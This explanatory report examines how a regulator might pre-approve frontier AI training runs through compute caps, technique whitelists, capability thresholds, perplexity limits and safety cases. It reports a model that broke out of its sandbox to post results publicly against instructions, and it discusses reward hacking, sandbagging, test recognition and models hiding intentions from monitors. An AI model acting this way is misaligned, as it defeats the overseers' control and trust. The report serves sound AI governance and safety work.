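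This disagreement reflects how little anyone knows about the amount of compute at which models become dangerous. MIRI proposes a very low limit because of this uncertainty. An approver that wanted to permit frontier training would need a higher limit and other evidence to defend it.

### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* appears to be the closest existing proposal to a set of pre-approved training configurations, because it combines bands of compute with a list of allowed techniques. The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, an American research institute, published it in November 2025 as a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI argues that superintelligence built with methods like today's would lead to human extinction. The treaty is meant to stop general AI from becoming more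 capable, so its limits are far too strict for a frontier developer.

Anyone could do a training run below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach that amount, and any larger group of chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

Before starting a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a country would report it to a Coalition Technical Body. The report would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and would check that the code used only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the model during training. If it saw worrying abilities or behaviour, it could pause that run or a whole class of runs.

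Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. That is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the drafters place near the state of the art in August 2025. They set the limit below the frontier to leave a margin in case training methods improve.

Post-training would have a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, aimed mainly at existing models. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many developers have released their models' parameters publicly. A treaty couldn't retrieve those parameters, but it could prevent anyone from improving the models substantially, because the draft counts all further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. The worked example's post-training allowance of 0.6×10^25 FLOP is 60 times this ceiling.

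Two provisions come close to approval in advance. Before each run, the Technical Body would agree to a set of small modifications, which the developer could make during training if it reported each one to the Technical Body. This is much like the FDA's predetermined change control plan, but for a single run. The Technical Body could also make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Projects in these fields could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or receive a presumption of approval between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. This presumption would let a developer plan several runs with some confidence, much as an envelope would.

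A developer training a general-purpose model would still need both inspectors to sign before it could start, even if it used only whitelisted techniques and stayed below 10^24 FLOP. To turn the scheme into an envelope, the drafters would have to let such runs begin once the developer has given notice, with inspection afterwards or at random.

### Who updates the list, and what is a technique?

Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body would maintain the whitelist and propose changes to it, which the United States and China could each veto as the first members of the Executive Council. The Technical Body's director could lower the compute limits immediately for 30 days if delay would create a security risk. This emergency power also covers the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of banned research, but the draft does not mention the whitelist among the things it covers.

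If an approved technique turned out to be dangerous, a country whose companies depended on it could veto its removal. The Technical Body could still pause the affected class of runs, but only if monitoring had revealed a problem. An agency that grants envelopes should be able to suspend a technique immediately and hear objections later.

The whitelist is designed for a field whose methods have largely stopped changing. The draft also bans research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, so few new techniques should appear, and inspectors who found one in a developer's code would treat it as evidence of illegal research. Frontier developers today change their methods constantly, so a list that took a year to update would force them to seek individual approval for most runs or to train with outdated methods.

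The list must also define its entries. The draft's definition of training methods covers the model's architecture, how it splits text into tokens, data selection and generation, the division of work among chips, and the training algorithms. It excludes prompting and other methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged. But it does not specify how detailed an entry should be, and the list's effect depends on that level of detail.

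If an entry allows "reinforcement learning with automatic scoring", a developer could use the same algorithm to teach a model to solve algebra problems, where a program checks the answer, or to break into computers, where a program checks whether the attack succeeded. A much narrower entry could specify the exact formula for adjusting the model's parameters, but the developer would then need approval for harmless refinements and could still train the model to hack.

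To limit risk, an entry would have to cover the purpose and scale of the training as well as the algorithm. In the example envelope, an entry might allow RL on ordinary programming tasks, scored by automatic tests, with up to 0.6×10^25 FLOP and no tasks that involve attacking other systems. The developer could then change the algorithm's settings freely but would need approval for a new kind of task. Two techniques that the approver examined separately might have a larger effect together, so before listing a technique, the approver could ask for the kind of assessment of combined effects that the FDA requires of device makers.

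Developers' training methods are valuable trade secrets, and competitors could learn from detailed entries if the approver published them. The approver could instead keep a confidential list for each developer, but then outsiders could not judge whether it had been too generous.

### Is compute a good enough measure?

The main argument for a compute limit is still that developers can estimate compute before training. MIRI's drafters say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they use compute because it is available. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes, but considers it the best option for now.

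Critics of compute limits argue that compute is a poor guide to danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether regulators should look at a system's actual risks regardless of how much computation it needed. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues that a threshold encourages developers to keep models just below it without making them less dangerous. Better training methods also let developers build more capable models with the same compute, so any fixed limit becomes less restrictive over time.

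A training limit also doesn't count the compute that a reasoning model uses to work through problems after training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more of this later compute usually has the same effect as using about 100 times more training compute. If that held for the example model, 3×10^25 FLOP of training could give the performance of 3×10^27 FLOP, which is above every ban in the proposed agreements. The estimate is rough, and they caution that later compute can substitute for training compute only within certain limits.

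These objections are more serious for an envelope than for a threshold, because whoever approves an envelope shares responsibility for any dangerous model trained within the limit.

The method list can correct part of this weakness. If it contains only techniques the approver has examined, the approver can compare a planned run of 3×10^25 FLOP with existing models trained in similar ways. That comparison is no longer reliable if the developer adopts a much more effective form of RL, even if the FLOP total stays the same. The approver therefore needs to approve the compute limit and the method list together, with the limit valid only for the listed methods.

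A list modelled on MIRI's would still not cover the time a model spends reasoning, because reasoning does not change the model's parameters. To cover it, the approver would have to require capability tests that let the model use at least as much compute as its future users could afford.

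## How would capability limits be written, and can they be predicted?

The example envelope limits the finished model's specific dangerous skills by ruling out "High" capability in cybersecurity or biology, and its general ability by setting a log-perplexity floor of 0.85. The approver must accept both terms before the model exists, so it needs limits that testers can apply and a way to forecast whether a planned run will cross them.

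### Limits on specific dangerous abilities

Most large developers already set limits of this kind for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine include capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define their thresholds. Signatories of the EU's code of practice commit to defining measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Neither the law nor the code specifies where the thresholds should be.

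The example envelope uses the levels from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI tracks abilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering cycle of a biological threat without human help |
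| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks from only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

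Once a model reaches High, OpenAI requires safeguards before release. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development and commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate ones. The example envelope is stricter because training stops at High.

The wording of each level affects how well it would work in a permit. OpenAI calls the one-fifth criterion a lagging indicator. Researchers could confirm it only after months of very fast progress, which is too late for a limit meant to prevent that progress. The biological High level is better suited to a permit because it compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays the same however capable other companies' models become.

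Other parts of company policy do depend on competitors. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies also revise their policies often. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the whole framework was under revision. A permit should therefore quote the policy's definitions or cite a dated version. Otherwise, the developer could change the limit by editing its own policy.

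Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached its ninth version by July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: one covers help with known weapons, and the other covers work on new ones that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist. The third covers AI systems that could sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors, and the fourth covers the automation of research. The 2025 version that METR examined dealt specifically with hacking, but none of the current thresholds does, so an approver who relied on Anthropic's list would have to find a cyber limit elsewhere.

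Anthropic considers the research threshold met if AI progress runs at double the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. If compute and the efficiency of training methods each normally grow threefold in a year, effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

Anthropic announced in a filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both judgements can be correct, because the threshold covers the pace of a company's research as well as the skill of a model. Tests on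 individual models could miss a change in that pace, so an envelope would need a separate condition for the developer.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds below its capability limits. The limits, called Critical Capability Levels, are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. The alerts are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the alerts. In April 2026, Google also added lower capability levels in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

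An envelope could copy this arrangement, much as a nuclear plant's automatic equipment acts before the plant reaches a safety limit. Google may move an alert threshold when it judges that the critical level is still distant, but under a permit only the approver should have that power. Reaching a critical level also doesn't necessarily stop training, because for misuse risks Google requires measures such as monitoring only before external release.

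### When nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the line

Anthropic admits that it cannot specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), an Italian article on the company's February revision of its safety policy, reports that some models came close to a threshold and Anthropic could not establish whether they had crossed it. Anthropic's biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. In the same revision, the company dropped its commitment to suspend training automatically when adequate safeguards were not ready.

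A permit therefore has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI faced this problem with Astra, then an unreleased model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability. It had reached that view the night before, after several days of new test results. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met that level.

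If a permit had banned only *confirmed* Critical capability, OpenAI could have continued training for those 25 days. A permit that required a halt as soon as the developer *could not rule out* the capability would have stopped training on 7 August. The stricter wording will sometimes halt training of a harmless model, perhaps for weeks. It would be reasonable for an approver that has agreed not to examine each run to accept this.

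### One measure of general ability

In a post for OpenAI, Pachocki proposed a limit for which developers would compare models by log-perplexity instead of a list of skills. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) dates the proposal to 22 November 2026. Log-perplexity is the measure behind the example envelope's floor of 0.85. If a passage has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to that number, about 2.8, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

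According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI's figures come from a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training. The middle column converts each score into the geometric average probability of the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability | What OpenAI reports or expects |
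|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

Small differences in the score therefore correspond to very large differences in ability. The step from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 window is about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

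Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Once developers reached the milestone, they would move on to the next limit.

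One argument for using prediction error is that it remains useful as models improve. Researchers had to abandon most of the benchmarks they used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because GPT-4 did so well on them, but they can still compare models by prediction error. It also captures better training methods, which a compute limit would not. Pachocki thinks AI systems could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring improves. Tenobrus, a METR employee whom thezvi quotes, considers perplexity much better than compute alone because it captures such advances, though he is unsure that it is the right measure. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, calls it a natural basis for limits.

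Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and it misses progress made outside pretraining. Finally, some text is unpredictable, so there is a lowest possible loss, but nobody knows what it is. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in ability. An approver might therefore find a margin of 0.05 wide enough at 0.90 but too narrow at 0.70.

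On 30 November, OpenAI adopted the idea in a company statement. It proposed limits on AI's intelligence relative to people's, and said these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably overseers can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

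The statement contains no figure for that threshold, no date and no test of monitorability. It does not name anyone to verify the results, and it does not commit OpenAI to a limit if other companies refuse. An approver could use the measure in these proposals but would have to write the rest of the rule.

### How well does the measure track ability?

OpenAI's curve shows a serious gap. On thezvi's reading, the curve stayed nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 while OpenAI greatly improved its models' reasoning, and it began to fall again only with GPT-5.3.

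Pachocki's distinction between creating abilities and drawing them out could explain this, since GPT-4 could already use step-by-step reasoning productively and OpenAI then trained its successors to do it well. Even if it does, the approver can't infer from a floor on log-perplexity how much ability a developer can draw out of a given base model. In the example envelope, the method list and the 0.6×10^25 FLOP left for post-training would have to limit that.

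The flat stretch may also be partly a measurement artefact. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects a measurement problem across the whole curve. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A more specific concern is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Suppose a model predicts a word as two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Its chance of producing the whole word is 0.36, and its log-perplexity is 0.51 per token. If another tokenizer treats the word as one token and the model gives it the same probability of 0.36, the log-perplexity is 1.02. The prediction is equally good, but the score is twice as high, and a higher score is worse. If OpenAI's newer tokenizer packs more text into each token and the company did not correct for it, later models would look worse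 than they are.

In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy propose a way to adjust scores for differences between tokenizers. An envelope could more simply require that tokens be counted with one reference tokenizer, whichever tokenizer the model uses. Otherwise, a developer could raise a score from 0.84 to about 0.86 by switching to a tokenizer that produces 2.5% fewer tokens.

In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objects that different companies' perplexity scores are not directly comparable. This is a serious problem for an industry-wide limit but less so for an envelope, which applies to one developer and can specify one dataset. Similarly, thezvi argues that the trend within one company's models matters most at first.

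*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity. For example, a model that always ranked the correct token first, but gave it a probability of only 51%, would have an accuracy of 100% and a log-perplexity of 0.67. A second model might give the correct token a probability of 99% in nine cases out of ten, and 10% in the remaining case, where it would prefer a wrong token. Its accuracy would be only 90%, but its log-perplexity would be lower, at 0.24. Such cases make small differences in perplexity an unreliable guide to accuracy, but they cast less doubt on comparisons between models as far apart as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

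The choice of text matters more for a permit. Pachocki concedes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what OpenAI trained them on. A developer could likewise train a model mostly on biology and stay above a floor measured only on code. The held-out dataset should therefore include text from every field in which the approver fears harm.

### Forecasting the loss of a planned run

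Developers can predict log-perplexity before training because it falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It is often called the Chinchilla formula, after the model they built to test their conclusions:

*loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ tokens^0.28*

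The first number estimates the lowest possible loss on their data. The second term is the error that remains because the model is finite, and the third is the error that remains because the training data are. For the run in the previous section, with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

*1.69 + 0.058 + 0.078 ≈ 1.83*

The run's loss could still fall near or below the envelope's floor of 0.85, because Hoffmann and colleagues used different text and a different tokenizer from OpenAI, and code is often easier to predict than ordinary prose. The formula is more useful for showing how slowly loss falls. With ten times the compute, divided equally between a larger model and more data, the predicted loss drops only to 1.79.

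The result also depends on how the formula is fitted. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the formula using data reconstructed from a chart in the original paper, and got 1.90 for the same run. The two estimates differ by about 0.08, even though they are based on largely the same experiments.

A developer can do better by fitting a formula to results from its own small models, using the training methods and held-out data it plans to use for the full run. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 and, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. An approver could ask for such a forecast with every notice of a run. A developer that changed its architecture or data would have to train a new set of small models first.

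### Why a loss forecast does not reveal new abilities

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not answer the approver's main question, which is what the model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said of OpenAI's curve that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

One reason is that log-perplexity is an average over all the text. Suppose a dangerous skill affects one token in a million, and the model's probability for that token rises from 0.01% to 90%. Log-perplexity would fall by only about 0.000009.

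Another reason is that many tasks require a chain of correct steps. If a cyberattack takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the attack in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 36% of attempts, and at 99%, in 82%. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a sudden jump in success on the whole task. Testers could track the steps instead, but only for attacks they have already thought of.

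Researchers have had some success in predicting scores on known tests. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used small models to predict two larger models' loss on test answers, then converted that loss into accuracy. The larger models had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and the small models used about 1% of their compute. The predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests, but the errors were larger on other tests.

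The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a similar exercise with programming problems. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a subset of them from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But on a test called Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as models grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further fall.

The broader evidence is less encouraging. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the scaling pattern.

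An error of 2 points would be good enough for many permits. If the limit were a 30% success rate on a hacking test and the forecast were 20%, the approver could be fairly confident that the model would stay under the limit. But Bhagia and colleagues' larger model used only about 4×10^23 FLOP, a sixtieth of the compute in the example pretraining run, and multiple-choice questions are much simpler than a long cyberattack. Forecasts of this kind also cover only abilities that someone has written a test for, and Pachocki warns that there may be no tests for the abilities he expects at 0.68 to 0.70.

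### What capability tests can miss

Because forecasts are weak, the developer must test the model during training, but those tests can also underestimate its abilities. The results depend on how hard the testers try to draw those abilities out. To learn much about an unfinished base model, they must fine-tune a copy of it and give it suitable tools and time to reason. Google tries to do this, but acknowledges that outsiders may put in far more effort than its own assessors do. METR found commitments to this kind of thorough testing in only seven of the twelve company policies.

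The number of attempts matters as well. If a model fails a hacking task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence:

*1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14*

An attacker who can run the model a thousand times might then succeed more than a hundred times.

Some models can recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI calls it sandbagging when a model's test results differ significantly from its performance in real conditions. When OpenAI suspects this, it either looks for a way to draw out the hidden ability or assumes a cautious upper estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that its models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that they may change suddenly with scale. Pachocki expects models to become still more aware of tests and training. Log-perplexity is probably harder to fake, because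 pretraining constantly pushes the model towards better predictions, but it does not show whether the model can break into a computer.

Tests also become too easy. When a model solves every task, its score shows the minimum ability it has, but not how much more it has. For an envelope that lasts 12 months, the approver should require some tasks that no current model can complete, and replace each task once a model completes it. Harder tasks take longer to write and run, so testers may fall behind when the developer's models are improving fastest.

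The example envelope's two output terms could then read as follows (again, invented wording):

> The developer must test the model after every 3×10^24 FLOP of training. Testers must fine-tune a copy for each task and give it the tools and reasoning time that a capable attacker would have. The developer must halt training if it cannot rule out High capability in cybersecurity or biology, as OpenAI defined those levels in April 2025. It must also halt if log-perplexity on the approver's dataset falls below 0.85, with tokens counted by the reference tokenizer.

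At the cluster's expected speed, the developer would have to run these tests about every four days.

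## What evidence could justify approving runs that have not happened yet?

The approver of an envelope has to decide before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested. At that point the developer can offer a safety case for the planned runs. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries later adopted them. OpenAI began applying the idea to its own training runs in 2026.

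### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "no model trained under this envelope will reach the live internet during training". The evidence might be the design of the network and the results of attempts to break out of it. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Even if the test results are accurate, the argument is weak unless it includes good reasons to expect that a network that contained existing models will also contain the planned ones, which may be better at breaking out.

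Anthropic wants a safety case to be clear and checkable, and ideally to establish an upper limit on the probability that training or deploying a system causes a catastrophe. Anthropic doubts that anyone can guarantee an AI system's safety mathematically.

A safety case for deployment covers a finished model, so the developer can test the exact version it plans to release and restrict who may use it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, which includes designing, training and fine-tuning a system. A safety case for training is harder to write because the model does not exist at the start and keeps changing until the end, so the developer has to rely more on the training process and the safeguards around it.

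Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, group the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that:

- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe;
- control measures would prevent one;
- the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one;
- credible AI advisers, themselves much more capable than today's, judge the model to be safe.

Before a run, the inability argument depends on weak forecasts of ability. The trustworthiness argument concerns a model that nobody has trained yet, and few people today would let an AI adviser decide whether a run is safe. But the developer can build controls, such as a sandbox (a closed computing environment) or a monitoring system, and test them by attacking them before the run begins. A safety case for training therefore relies mostly on control.

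Even well-chosen claims can be hard to apply to a future run. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo Research, an outside assessor, is to examine at OpenAI. They are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions, that tough tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims about training and internal use concern the past. For an envelope, the developer would have to show that the tasks and scoring rules it plans to use in training will not encourage subversion.

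### OpenAI's rules for its own training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

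The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only RL. They leave out pretraining, which accounts for 80% of the compute in the worked example. Starting with RL makes some sense because a model may run programs and use other tools during it, but the abilities the model uses there come largely from pretraining.

The technical guidelines begin with *alignment training*, which should make the model act as its developer intends. The main concern is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. If a model exploits a loophole in a programming task, the training software rewards the cheat and the model becomes more likely to cheat again. OpenAI wants AI agents and people to check the training data for such flaws, and wants scoring systems to penalise attempts to exploit them. Developers should also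 track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which the run may not proceed. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model that earns points for its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions from monitors.

Under *containment*, OpenAI wants developers to attack their own sandboxes and networks using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. That way, the attacks become more skilled as the model does. OpenAI also wants developers to keep unalterable records of what agents do.

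*Monitoring* should have high recall, meaning that it catches nearly all the harmful actions it looks for, even if it also raises false alarms. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described a weaker rule, under which staff had 30 minutes to establish that an urgent alert was false and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. An automatic pause does not depend on staff responding, but it does not help if someone acknowledges the alert and misjudges it. OpenAI estimated the same month that monitoring added about 20% to the inference compute (the compute for running models) that it covered.

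*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes rules that OpenAI also set for its managers. After the training team writes its safety case, another team member looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Any one of them can veto the run, so the head of safety can stop it even if the others approve.

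The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI includes this in performance reviews. If anyone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must immediately start its plan to pause every affected run. Under an envelope, one such flaw could stop all of a developer's runs at once, because they would probably share the same sandboxes.

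These checks depend on people who work for the company and know what a delay would cost it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would give vetoes to the board and technical staff too. He worries that a case built as a list of risks will omit the ones nobody thought of. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. An approver should want this as well, because if a model tried to escape 50 times and the sandbox held each time, a record of only successful escapes would show nothing wrong.

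David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning, argues that specific rules are not enough without a change of culture. thezvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, arguing that determined people can get around any rule. A regulator could give a dissent more weight by reading it alongside the safety case.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) places these procedures in three successive stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests models in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use the models for practical work, and in external deployment, outsiders can use them too. A model must pass a safety review before it advances. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during research because it is less certain then that the model will behave well, and it now trains frontier models without live internet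 access.

All training under an envelope would take place in the research stage. Reviews between stages would limit what happens to a model afterwards, but the decision to start a run would still depend on the kind of safety case described in September.

### The argument from smaller runs

The most direct evidence about a large run comes from smaller ones that use the same methods. Suppose the developer in the example wants to use the full 3×10^25 FLOP. It first trains three smaller models, each with about three times the compute of the one before. It increases parameters and training data in equal proportion and keeps the same split between pretraining and post-training.

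| Total compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Days on the registered cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1×10^24 | 38 billion | 3.8 trillion | 1.6 |
| 3.3×10^24 | 67 billion | 6.7 trillion | 4.8 |
| 10^25 | 115 billion | 11.5 trillion | 14 |
| 3×10^25 | 200 billion | 20 trillion | 43 |

The three smaller runs take about 21 days and almost half as much compute as the largest run, and testing takes additional time. This is a substantial burden, although the developer may be able to use the smaller models for other purposes.

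If behaviour changes smoothly with compute, these runs are quite informative. Suppose testers give each model the same 10,000 tasks and count how often it exceeds its instructions. In this invented example, the rates for the three smaller models are 0.5%, 0.7% and 1.0%. The rate grows about 1.4-fold at each step, so if the trend continues, it will be about 1.4% for the largest run. Allowing for chance variation in the three counts, the 95% range is roughly 1.0% to 2.0%. If the permit allowed at most 2%, the developer could reasonably argue for going ahead.

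That range is valid only if the trend continues, and three points are too few to check this properly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so the risk could change within a threefold step. If a similar change began just above 10^25 FLOP and progressed evenly on a logarithmic scale, it would be about two-thirds complete at 3×10^25, and none of the smaller runs would have shown any sign of it.

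A clean record on the smaller runs also can't rule out rare failures. If a model completes 10,000 tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence. In the worked example, the RL allowance is enough for more than 100 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each, if the developer trains on one attempt in ten. At a rate of 0.03%, over 30,000 of those attempts would be failures. Even if the larger model behaved no worse than the smaller ones, the developer would need containment and monitoring to deal with these failures.

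Testing checkpoints during the run provides some of the missing evidence between 10^25 and 3×10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, the subject of *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods. If the methods stayed the same, that would mean only one test between 10^25 FLOP and the end of the run, at 2×10^25. The example envelope requires a test after every 3×10^24 FLOP, so testers would examine the model six times between 10^25 and the final test. If a dangerous ability developed over several of those intervals, they would have a good chance of seeing it before it had fully developed.

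The testing intervals suit pretraining better than RL. Pretraining ends at 2.4×10^25 FLOP, so the developer would test the model only once during RL before the final test at 3×10^25. RL may change a model's behavior far more than pretraining with the same amount of compute, so a permit should require more frequent tests during RL. It should also require the developer to pause training until the results are in, because the developer could otherwise add another 2×10^24 FLOP during three days of testing.

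OpenAI relied on evidence from smaller runs in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capability. It had already paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that its largest planned RL run would remain on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that this work caused significant costs and delays. The hold ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

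The decision shows that a leading developer considers smaller runs useful enough to delay its largest one for them. But OpenAI's August announcement did not give the size of the smaller runs or the results that would have kept the large run on hold. An approver should set both before the smaller runs begin. Otherwise the developer will choose the passing threshold after it has seen the results, while an expensive cluster sits idle.

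### Failures that earlier evidence missed

A month before that announcement, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model for which evidence from earlier systems had been misleading. The company had trained the model to work unsupervised for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI evaluated it and allowed limited internal use, during which it misbehaved in ways the evaluations had missed.

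In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on an internal channel. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, found one and posted them on a public site. Earlier models had given up at such obstacles. Testers who studied only those models could have recorded perfect containment without learning what a more persistent model would do. In other cases, each action looked acceptable by itself, but the sequence led to something OpenAI would not have approved.

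OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

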